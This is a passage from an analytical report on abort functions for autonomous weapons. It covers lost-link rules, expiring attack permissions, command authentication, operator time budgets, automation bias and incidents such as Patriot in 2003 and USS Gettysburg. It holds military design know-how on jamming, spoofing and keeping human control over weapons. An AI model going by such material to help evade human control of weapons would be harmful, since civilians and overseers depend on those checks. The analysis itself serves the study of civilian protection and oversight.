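Sari's reading is slightly less restrictive, because the munition could break off whenever it detected people nearby. But it would also have to avoid excessive damage to homes and shops, which in a town are nearly always close to the target. A munition that met these conditions would seldom strike. The automatic abort on Israel's Harpy would not be enough. According to the manufacturer's description, which Sari cites, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting, but a radar may keep transmitting while a school bus passes.

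Under the narrower reading, there is no duty to cancel after launch if nobody could carry it out, but the commander still had to weigh the expected harm beforehand. In an invented example, civilians are within lethal range of the radar 40% of the time, and a strike when they are there kills five of them on average, so the expected number of civilian deaths is two per launch. If a link let an operator prevent 80% of the strikes that would kill civilians, that number would fall to 0.4. An attack that would be disproportionate without the link might be proportionate with it, so the lack of an abort function can make an attack unlawful even if no rule requires one.

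*An abortable model in stock but not chosen.* To attack a radar near a village, the commander chooses a munition that nobody can stop after launch, although an otherwise identical version with an abort link is available. On all three readings, this probably breaches the clause on choosing weapons unless the commander has a good reason. Even the narrower reading applies, because the commander had the practical possibility of choosing the other version. The choice itself would be the breach, even if no civilian comes near the radar.

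A shortage can be a good reason not to use an abortable munition, since a commander may save the last few for an attack in which they are likely to protect more people. Jamming may be another reason, but only if it makes the link nearly useless. If the link would work in 30% of attacks, and the operator would then stop half of the strikes that endanger civilians, the link would prevent 15% of those strikes. That is enough reason to use the abortable model when doing so does not disadvantage the mission.

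Price is more controversial. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* has listed financial cost among the factors that can affect whether a precaution is feasible. Michael Schmitt, a prominent defender of commanders' discretion and a co-author of the early defence of autonomous weapons, argued in 2005 that expense is irrelevant once an army has bought the equipment and supplied it to its forces. In his view, the army must then use it if it is available, makes military sense and will reduce harm to civilians.

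On Sari's reading, a commander could also defend choosing the version without a link if it recognized targets and civilians more reliably than an operator could, because it might then be the better precaution. The commander would need evidence of this greater reliability before the attack.

| Legal position | Example | Effect of an abort function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon unlawful in itself | A munition that nobody could direct at a military objective in any normal use | None, unless it lets a person check every target dependably and in time |
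| Unlawful use of a lawful weapon | Searching an inhabited town for 90 minutes without a link | May reduce the expected harm enough to make the attack lawful, but often will not |
| Unlawful use of a lawful weapon | Choosing the model nobody can stop, without good reason, for an attack near a village | Choosing the abortable model removes this breach |
| Unlawful use of a lawful weapon | Letting the attack continue when a convoy makes the expected harm excessive | The operator has one and must use it |
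| Lawful use without an abort function | A short search over sea that the navy has good reason to believe will stay empty | Adds protection, but existing law probably does not require it |

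## What happens when the abort command cannot get through

When a weapon and its operator lose communication for any reason, known as a lost link, the operator cannot cancel an attack, even one that has plainly become unlawful. The weapon then follows a rule that staff chose before launch.

### Why links fail

The radio signals that carry video and commands travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block them. If the operator in the running example is 80 km from the target and has an antenna five metres above flat ground, the munition drops below the operator's radio horizon at a height of about 300 metres. If it descends steadily from 1,000 metres during its 12-second dive, no abort command can reach it directly in the last 3.5 seconds.

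Relay drones and satellites can pass a signal over the horizon, but they add equipment that may fail. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of military technology in Ukraine, reports that ground robots can lose their satellite connection under foliage and that relay drones are easy to detect. A geostationary satellite also delays the picture and the command by about a quarter of a second each, or about half a second in total. That delay hardly matters in a 90-minute search, but it is about 4% of the dive.

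Links also fail without enemy interference. The Pentagon's chief operational tester reviewed the US Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, and found that more than half of its missions were incomplete, largely because of link problems. According to Breaking Defense (2011), the admiral in charge objected to a standard that counted a five-hour mission as a failure because of a five-minute dropout. His objection is reasonable for a surveillance flight but much weaker for an abort function, because five minutes is long enough for 25 dives like the one in the example. After an American Predator drone disappeared in September 2017, an Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board concluded that, for unknown reasons, its operators had lost the link and could not re-establish it.

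A link may also depend on a company. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026) found that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. If an autonomous weapon had relied on that connection for its abort command, the company's decision would have triggered the weapon's lost-link rule.

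Operators sometimes break contact deliberately. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026), a study based largely on interviews in Kyiv, reports that any radio emission in Ukraine may give away a unit's position. An operator could transmit only to abort and still receive the munition's video. But the munition's video transmissions could reveal its own position, and it could not detect a failed link from the operator's silence.

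### Autonomy as an answer to jamming

Armies often add autonomy so that a weapon can finish its task without a communications link. Requiring the weapon to stop when the link fails would cancel much of that benefit, but letting it continue means no human can abort it when the enemy is interfering. Better engineering can make lost links rarer, but someone still has to choose between these outcomes when a link does fail.

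Sweijs and colleagues report that jamming constantly brings down reconnaissance and strike drones in the war in Ukraine. One Ukrainian operator told them of losing 15 reconnaissance drones in a single day. They call interference with radio signals the "primary driver" of AI-enabled drones. In one common design, the pilot chooses a target, the software locks on to its image, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself even if jamming cuts the connection.

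CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so that an attack needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The baseline is uncertain. A soldier who kept statistics on drone sorties in Ukraine wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% hit the intended target, or 20–30% counting missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. Against a 43% baseline, autonomous guidance would less than double the success rate. Jamming also does not explain the whole gain, since CSIS attributes part of it to pilots needing less skill.

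In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to Trench Art, a publication on military affairs, large-scale use of the technology began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The longer-range drones can strike 30 to 200 km away and home in on targets semi-autonomously, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Russia has comparable projects. ISW reports that, according to the developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone, once an operator has chosen a target, the drone can strike it without further contact.

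Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense, because a person picks the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that pilots still fly them by hand until the final approach. CSIS found that operators can override the autonomous functions, but an override sent by radio is least likely to work during jamming, which is also what makes those functions useful.

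The pilot's earlier choice still matters after the link fails. CSIS gives an average range of 1 km for recognizing targets in combat, which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 36 seconds. A pedestrian walks about 50 metres in that time, so the pilot's last view of the target is only slightly out of date. The munition in the running example could lose its link 40 minutes before it selects a target, and then no person would ever look at that target. The Ukrainian evidence therefore supports letting a drone finish an attack that a person has just chosen much more than it supports letting a weapon search for targets after its operator has lost contact.

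### Control through a cable

A fibre-optic cable lets a human operator send an abort command even when radio is jammed. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries video and commands in place of radio. Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its central procurement agency in 2025, and by April 2026 that year's deliveries had already passed 92% of the 2025 total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models had risen from about a fifth of the drones in use in the National Guard to 70%. The National Guard may not be typical, since the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia.

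A fibre-optic cable adds weight, which makes the drone slower and harder to control, Kostiuk and colleagues note. Other drones can sever the fibre by crossing its path, so most systems now carry a backup radio, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that Ukrainian troops have also complained of shortages and defective drones. The price of a 50 km spool of fibre has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350.

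Cable length is the main obstacle to using fibre to send an abort command to a loitering munition. Russian fibre-optic drones typically fly 10 to 25 km, though some reportedly reach 65 km. A munition searching at 100 km/h for 90 minutes would fly 150 km, so it would use up 25 km of cable in 15 minutes and 65 km in 39 minutes. Fibre therefore suits short attacks in which a person picks the target, but it could not carry an abort command throughout a search that long.

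### What each lost-link rule risks

The table lists five rules that staff could give a loitering munition. Each creates a different danger, and all but the first give the enemy a reason to cut the link.

| Rule | Harm it risks | What the enemy gains by cutting the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | A wrong strike that nobody can stop | Little, because the attack goes ahead |
| Hold fire and wait | The munition circles until its power runs out or somebody shoots it down | Protection for as long as the jamming lasts |
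| Return | An armed munition arrives near friendly troops or gets lost on the way | The attack ends, and the flight home may reveal the launch site |
| Land | Civilians find an armed munition | The attack ends, and the enemy may capture the munition |
| Self-destruct | Fragments fall on whoever is below | Each munition that loses its link destroys itself |

A munition that holds fire still needs another rule for when its power runs low. Reserving power to return leaves less time to search. If the launch site is 50 km away and the munition flies at 100 km/h, it must keep half an hour of power in reserve, which would cut a 90-minute search to an hour. The munition also has to find its way back, and satellite navigation has become so unreliable near the front that users told Sweijs and colleagues "GPS is dead". A munition whose link is jammed may therefore be unable to determine its position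 as well.

Jamming also changes the balance between missed and false aborts. In the earlier invented case, 50 of 1,000 attacks are wrong. If 30% of both wrong and lawful attacks lose their link, a rule that stops the munition when the link is lost would prevent 15 wrong attacks and 285 lawful ones, or 19 lawful attacks for each wrong one.

But an enemy will choose where to jam. It has good reason to put jammers beside its radars and little reason to put them beside a civilian installation that the munition might mistake for one. If 60% of lawful attacks and 10% of wrong ones lose their link, the same rule prevents 570 lawful attacks and five wrong ones. A commander could fairly object that the rule then protects the enemy far more than it protects civilians.

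The numbers would be different around a town, because a defender who jams incoming drones to protect a power station or a city makes link loss most common where civilians are most exposed. A rule that lets the munition continue after losing its link would remove human supervision from the attacks that need it most. Neither rule is best everywhere, so staff need to consider where the enemy is likely to jam as well as how often.

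Real procedures often combine several rules. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* describes what the Shadow, a small American reconnaissance drone, does when it loses its link. After 15 seconds without a signal, it flies to a point chosen for holding and ditching, and circles there. If it has not regained the link within an hour, it stops its engine and opens a parachute. The crew programs this sequence before launch.

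A 15-second wait after losing the link is sensible for a reconnaissance drone but useless in a 12-second dive. If the example's munition lost its link as the dive began, it would strike three seconds before the rule took effect. The dive needs a much shorter wait, but a munition that waits one second and needs three more to turn aside will still strike if the link fails in the last four seconds.

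### A permission that expires

An abort command works only if the weapon receives it. Designers can instead give the weapon a permission to attack that expires unless the operator renews it. If the renewals stop arriving, the weapon holds fire or breaks off its attack, whether the cause is jamming, a hill blocking the signal, a broken transmitter or the operator's death.

Losing an abort command causes a missed abort, whereas losing the renewals of an expiring permission causes a false abort if the attack was lawful. An expiring permission therefore protects civilians when the link fails, but it also lets an enemy stop lawful attacks by cutting the link. Operators still need an abort command, because an operator who notices a school bus during the weapon's dive cannot always wait for the current permission to expire.

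The length of the permission strongly affects how often it expires by mistake. Suppose the operator's station sends a renewal every second and one in five gets lost at random. If the permission expires after five losses in a row, the chance of at least one false expiry in a 90-minute search is about 75%. If it takes ten losses in a row, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,300. Real losses come in clusters, for example when the munition passes behind a hill, so the true chances would be higher. But a ten-second permission would also let the munition complete most of a dive after losing contact. A reasonable design would use a long permission during the search and a short one, with more frequent renewals, during the dive.

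If the station automatically renews the munition's permission to attack, the renewal shows that the link works but not that anyone is watching. Requiring the operator to hold down a switch, as some train drivers must, shows that a person is present. Neither method shows that anyone has judged the target. To show that, the operator would have to approve each attack after seeing the target, and the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

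An army that expects heavy jamming can give one longer permission in advance. An operator might authorize ten minutes of searching just before the munition enters the jammed area. The munition needs no link during that time, and the permission works much like the set limits in Directive 3000.09. This method gives the operator more control than a self-destruct timer set for the end of a mission, because the operator can refuse to renew the permission once the search area has filled with refugees.

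### False commands and enemy control

An enemy can attack any channel that carries an abort command. Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish between jamming, spoofing and hacking a signal. Jamming prevents a genuine command from arriving, whereas a successful intruder could send a false one that stops a lawful attack, renews a permission the operator wanted to expire or, in the worst case, gives the weapon a new target.

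Authentication is the usual defence against forged commands. Each command carries a code that only someone with the right secret key can produce, and the weapon rejects any command whose code is wrong or out of date. This does nothing against jamming, which keeps the command from arriving at all. Authentication can also block a genuine abort command, because the weapon may reject it if staff load the wrong key or the clocks at the two ends are out of sync.

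Designers can reduce the damage an intruder could cause by limiting what each channel can do. If a receiver can only stop the munition, an intruder who defeats its authentication can cause false aborts but cannot redirect the weapon. India's proposal to count redirection to another target as a form of abort would require a channel that can do more, and that channel would need stronger protection. Giving each munition its own key would prevent an enemy who captures one from using its key to command the rest.

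Authentication does not prevent mistakes by legitimate users. UAS Vision reported that Pentagon testers found a Fire Scout operator's headset cord had hit the space bar and started the self-destruct countdown. An irreversible abort such as self-destruction needs a confirmation step, even though that takes time, while a harmless one such as holding fire can have a simple control.

### The Fire Scout flight of August 2010

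On 2 August 2010, a Fire Scout took off from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland, on a routine test flight. About 75 minutes later, its operators lost contact. The aircraft should have returned to base by itself, but it veered northwest and flew more than 30 km into the restricted airspace around Washington, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal (2010). The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who put the loss of contact at about 20 minutes and the aircraft's distance from Washington at about 40 miles.

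The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the Fire Scout depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by *Aviation Week*, more specifically describes a command that apparently reached the aircraft just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The aircraft abandoned the routine, but the link did not last, so neither the operators nor the routine controlled it.

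A failure of this kind is easy to miss in testing. SpaceWar's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* describes an earlier flight test in which the Fire Scout recovered and shut itself down after losing communications. That test showed that the routine could work, but not what would happen if a command interrupted it. Jamming often makes a link cut in and out rather than fail completely, so commands could interrupt the routine more often in war than on a test range. One remedy is to let the routine continue until the operator has fully re-established control, although this would cause some false aborts when the link recovers quickly.

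The Fire Scout's operators had a second ground station and air traffic controllers who knew about the problem. The US Air Force needed a more drastic backup on 13 September 2009, when it lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a type of armed drone, on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says the drone stayed on course to leave the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that the Reaper was heading towards Tajikistan and that an F-15E fighter fired a missile at it. An army could hardly count on intercepting a small loitering munition this way, especially over enemy territory.

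### Rules for different settings

Continuing an attack after the link is lost is easiest to defend when a person has just chosen the target and the weapon will reach it within seconds. An operator who chooses to attack a tank in an empty field with a short-range drone, and then loses the link, has already made the most important judgement. If the tank is on a road with civilian traffic, the risk during those seconds is greater, and the drone should turn aside if it can.

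It can also be acceptable for a munition to continue an autonomous search over empty sea or desert, provided its permission to search expires soon and it then disarms itself. A longer search would need that permission to be renewed, even if jamming blocked the renewals and so ended some lawful missions.

Where civilians may enter the search area, the munition should hold fire soon after the link fails, because nobody can then respond if they arrive. It can wait a few minutes for the link to return, then fly to a place that staff have chosen where it can end its flight safely. The enemy can exploit this rule by jamming the link, and the army has to accept that risk or use another weapon. However, a jammer's transmissions help the army locate it.

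Returning to base suits reusable drones whose route home avoids people and does not depend entirely on satellite navigation. Landing is more suitable when friendly forces control the ground, and self-destruction is more suitable when capture would be dangerous and nobody is underneath. A ground robot usually has a simpler option, which is to stop and hold fire.

Unlike all of these, a ship's defensive gun can receive commands by cable inside the hull, where an enemy cannot easily jam them. Damage could break the cable while a missile is seconds away, and a gun that stopped automatically might leave the crew defenceless. The gun could keep operating for a few seconds within a narrow sector that the crew has already cleared of friendly and civilian aircraft, then stop unless someone renews its permission. The crew should also have a second way to cut its power.

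## Whether a person can notice and stop a wrong attack in time

Even with a working link, the operator has to see the attack begin, understand what the munition is attacking and decide that the attack is wrong before sending an abort command. The munition then needs time to turn away. Critics say that a veto gives only nominal control because these steps usually take longer than the time available. Part of that claim can be checked by comparing the two times.

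### A budget for the 12-second dive

The times in the table are illustrative. They describe an alert operator who is watching one munition and has a clear picture.

| Step | What happens | Time | Total since the dive began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See | Video of the dive reaches the operator | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Understand | The operator notices the dive and what lies under it | 3 s | 3.5 s |
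| Decide | The operator concludes that the attack is wrong | 4 s | 7.5 s |
| Command | The abort command goes out and arrives | 1 s | 8.5 s |
| Respond | The munition turns away | 1 s | 9.5 s |

This leaves 2.5 seconds to spare, but seven of the seconds used depend on the operator, whose time varies. The equipment needs 2.5 seconds, so the operator can take up to 9.5 seconds before the abort comes too late. Suppose the operator's median time is 7 seconds, and about two-thirds of the times fall between 4 and 11.5 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for reaction times, an operator who always makes the right decision still finishes soon enough in only 73% of cases.

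One second is also an optimistic estimate of the time needed to turn away. A munition that accelerates sideways at 4 g for one second moves its point of impact by about 20 metres, which may not save anyone standing beside the target. A less agile munition that manages 1.6 g needs five seconds to move it by 200 metres. If the munition must therefore begin turning at least five seconds before impact, the abort command has to arrive by the seventh second. In the budget it arrives after 8.5 seconds, which is 1.5 seconds too late even though the operator has done nothing wrong. With the same spread of human times, only 31% of aborts would succeed.

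### One operator and ten munitions

An operator watching ten munitions may be looking at the wrong video feed when one of them dives. Suppose the operator checks the feeds in turn, for two seconds each. A whole dive can then begin and end between two looks at the same feed. With the original time budget, the abort is in time only if the operator reaches the right feed within the spare 2.5 seconds, which happens in one dive out of eight.

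An alarm that immediately brings up the diving munition's video removes that wait, but dives may still overlap. Each dive occupies the operator for seven seconds, so the operator will get to a second dive too late if it begins less than 4.5 seconds after the first. If the ten munitions dive at random moments over 90 minutes, any given dive has less than a 1% chance of following another that closely. If they all dive within the same minute, perhaps because the enemy has switched on its radars to meet an air raid, the chance is about half. If all ten dive at once, the operator can judge only one in time.

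A single command that aborts all ten attacks would help, because the operator could send it after noticing one mistake. But if only one attack was wrong, the command would also stop nine lawful ones, so a commander might tell operators to use it sparingly.

### What experiments have found

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how well 42 US Navy personnel could supervise simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, performance fell significantly on three measures, and participants understood the situation less well. The results suggested that performance deteriorates once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

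By that rule, an operator who spends seven seconds on each dive could handle about six dives a minute if no two overlapped. Redirecting a cruise missile in flight is a different task from vetoing an attack within seconds, so it does not follow that one person can safely supervise 12 diving munitions.

Operators make mistakes even when they have enough time. Automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation, leads people to miss problems the machine fails to flag or to follow its wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. They followed the aid's wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments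 contradicted it.

If operators accepted wrong attacks at that 65% rate, and 73% of their aborts arrived in time, they would stop only about a quarter of the wrong attacks. Students in a simulated cockpit are an imperfect guide to soldiers, who have more training but also more reason to fear hesitating. Still, the experiment shows why a budget based on the operator recognizing every error is too optimistic.

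Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting of AI, so an army should test its crews' judgement after training instead of assuming that familiarity will make them careful.

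None of these experiments tested trained crews who had 12 seconds to veto each attack in a long series where most attacks were correct. Such a test would also need a real penalty for stopping lawful attacks, since an operator who stopped every attack would get a perfect score for catching mistakes.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system provides evidence from war. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the human causes of Patriot's accidents in Iraq. He explains that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

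American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but got no reply. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

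The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The Patriot computer used very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture. No one had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

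The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley's 2007 report says less than ten seconds. They may be measuring different intervals, but neither document explains the discrepancy. The board's figure is probably more reliable for the whole event, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from British and American personnel. A minute is about six times as long as the time allowed for the dive, so if the board is right, lack of time was not the main problem.

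The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had trained mainly to recognize generic threats, rather than threats specific to Iraq or false alarms. The board judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own inquiry found no negligence by the crew.

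After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check targets again before Patriot fired. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* recounts that units therefore left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot was killed.

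Central Command described the order differently. Its summary, quoted in a *Washington Post* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, was that the operators believed they had accurately detected a missile and that the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. In that version, the launch was deliberate. In both versions, people acted on a threat that did not exist, but in Hawley's they had also lost track of their own safeguard and did not realise that turning the launchers back on amounted to ordering an attack.

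The system had an abort function, but the people who could have used it thought they were shooting at a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

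Real threats were also rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, compared nine engagements of ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still produce about four false threats. A crew that trusted the system because of its low error rate would then be wrong about almost a third of the apparent missiles, which would be friendly aircraft.

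### What the Army changed after Patriot's accidents

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

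The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch. It also changed training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It tried out a fire coordination centre, where more people with more information would contribute to each decision than in a van with two operators.

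Hawley observed a test of software that the Army had developed partly to correct the failures of 2003, and found that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too frequent. Training for the test had covered the scheduled events but had not brought crews up to the required standard. A decade later, he reported that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He also thought that crews left their jobs too soon to become proficient.

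Hawley's judgement that people are very poor at supervising automation is expert opinion based mainly on one weapon. He does not oppose automation where large numbers of ballistic missiles might overwhelm a crew. But his long involvement makes him a useful witness, and his warnings were not simply hindsight, since he had described the same dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992.

### Five minutes without a cease-fire

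In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ship's commanding officer decided to fire, so it was not operating as an autonomous weapon. The accident shows how slowly an abort order can pass through an organization even when people ordered the attack.

When USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The investigation found that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aircrew ejected from the first jet and survived. The second missile passed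 one or two plane lengths behind a second jet.

The ship's identification system and data link had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch did not know the identification system was down that night and thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the accident to insufficient joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision strongly enough. The cruiser had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

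The budget above gives an operator four seconds to decide, on the assumption that whoever recognizes the mistake can also stop the attack. If the operator has to persuade a superior first, the decision could easily take minutes. An army that wants operators to abort attacks within a 12-second dive needs to let them do so without asking permission, and not punish them for honest mistakes.

### The gun at Lohatla

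On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun stood at the right-hand end of a row of eight, spaced 20 metres apart. Technicians had just repaired a stoppage. When the crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired along the row, according to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

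The published statement describes a burst of 15 to 20 shots in less than a second. Press accounts of what the minister told parliament differ. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives one-eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. Even two seconds is shorter than the three seconds the budget allows for noticing an attack, so no human abort could have prevented most of the deaths.

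A military board of inquiry found that the mechanical connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. The board and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence. The gun was in manual mode, with its barrel supposedly clamped in position, so the accident is not evidence of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target.

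It is less clear why nothing physically stopped the barrel. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, told Engelbrecht that end-stops would have kept the gun within its permitted arc and cut its power, but that they were apparently missing, which he considered negligence. An opposition politician also asked about the gun's static safety pins and demanded the full report, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. For a fault this fast, a simple mechanical barrier is far more useful than an emergency button. The official finding explains what broke, but it does not settle whether such a barrier should have contained the failure.

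### Which remedies buy enough time

The table compares four designs in the example, using the same assumed spread of human times. The last three use the less agile munition, which must start turning five seconds before impact.

| Design | Time available to the operator | Aborts in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 12-second dive | 9.5 s | 73% |
| Last safe turn five seconds before impact | 5.5 s | 31% |
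| The same, with a display that cuts the median human time from 7 to 5 seconds | 5.5 s | 58% |
| The same, with the original display and 30 seconds of circling before the dive | 35.5 s | More than 99% |

The most effective way to give the operator more time is to slow the attack. The munition could select a target, alert the operator and circle for 30 seconds before diving. If ten munitions selected targets at once, one operator could check about five of them in time. The weapon could also gather better evidence while circling, which the Tornado inquiry suggests can matter as much as the operator's reaction. But the delay also gives the enemy another 30 seconds to shoot the munition down or switch off the radar.

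The 99% figure covers only operators who recognize the mistake. If automation bias leads operators to accept 65% of wrong attacks, those attacks would go ahead however much time the operators had.

Better displays can help with both problems, particularly if they show why the weapon classified an object as a target and which information is missing. Operators tend to trust a symbol that shows no sign of uncertainty. A warning that the identification system had failed might have made the Gettysburg's crew more cautious. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software often has confusing interfaces because developers hear from operators only during final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. Having operators test early versions would be relatively cheap.

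Giving each operator fewer munitions to supervise reduces overlapping dives, but it requires more staff and does not make a long, uneventful watch easier. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Shorter shifts might help, though an operator who watches a single munition for hours may be less alert than one with enough to do.

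Drills are useful only if they include errors by the weapon. Before 2003, Patriot's tactical control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and their ability to keep track of other aircraft had deteriorated, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's inquiry criticized "rote drills". A crew that practises launching far more often than aborting will probably be worse at aborting. The Defense Science Board wanted confusing exercises with surprises that crews hadn't been briefed on. That seems right, but the later Patriot tests suggest that an army also has to keep experienced people in the job.

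### Where a human abort is realistic

A person has a realistic chance to intervene while a loitering munition is searching. An operator who learns that refugees have entered the area has minutes to recall the munition. The operator can also realistically stop the final attack if the munition circles first, the operator has a clear picture and few attacks overlap. If the munition dives directly at the target in 12 seconds, a human abort may prevent some mistakes, but a commander should not count on it to make an otherwise unacceptable attack safe.

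Whether a Patriot crew can stop a wrong attack in time depends on the target. A crew that has a minute to examine a suspected anti-radiation missile can question the classification, ask another unit or wait for the track to change. Against a ballistic missile, the crew may have only seconds, and hesitation could let a warhead through. Automatic fire is therefore easier to justify against ballistic missiles, provided the system can tell missiles from aircraft far more reliably than it did in 2003.

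Ships' defensive guns and active protection systems, which shoot down rockets approaching a vehicle, are faster still. The ICRC counts both among the weapons whose users can cancel an attack, but an operator often can't realistically stop a single interception. A rocket travelling at 300 metres per second from 100 metres away arrives in a third of a second, before the operator would see it on video. The crew can still switch the system off between engagements, but people have to be clear of its line of fire before it shoots.

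When a swarm of munitions attacks simultaneously, one operator has much the same choice as a gun crew. The operator can stop the whole group, or hold it back before the attack starts, but cannot judge each target.

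## Whether a weapon can detect its own errors and stop itself

One operator cannot judge ten munitions that dive at once, but each munition could carry a computer that checks its attack. The main advantage is speed. The operator in the time budget above needs seven seconds to judge a dive. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for driverless cars that adds little more than a millisecond to the computing time of the software it checks. A self-abort also needs no radio link, so jamming cannot block it. However, the computer can stop a wrong attack only if its data shows that the attack is wrong.

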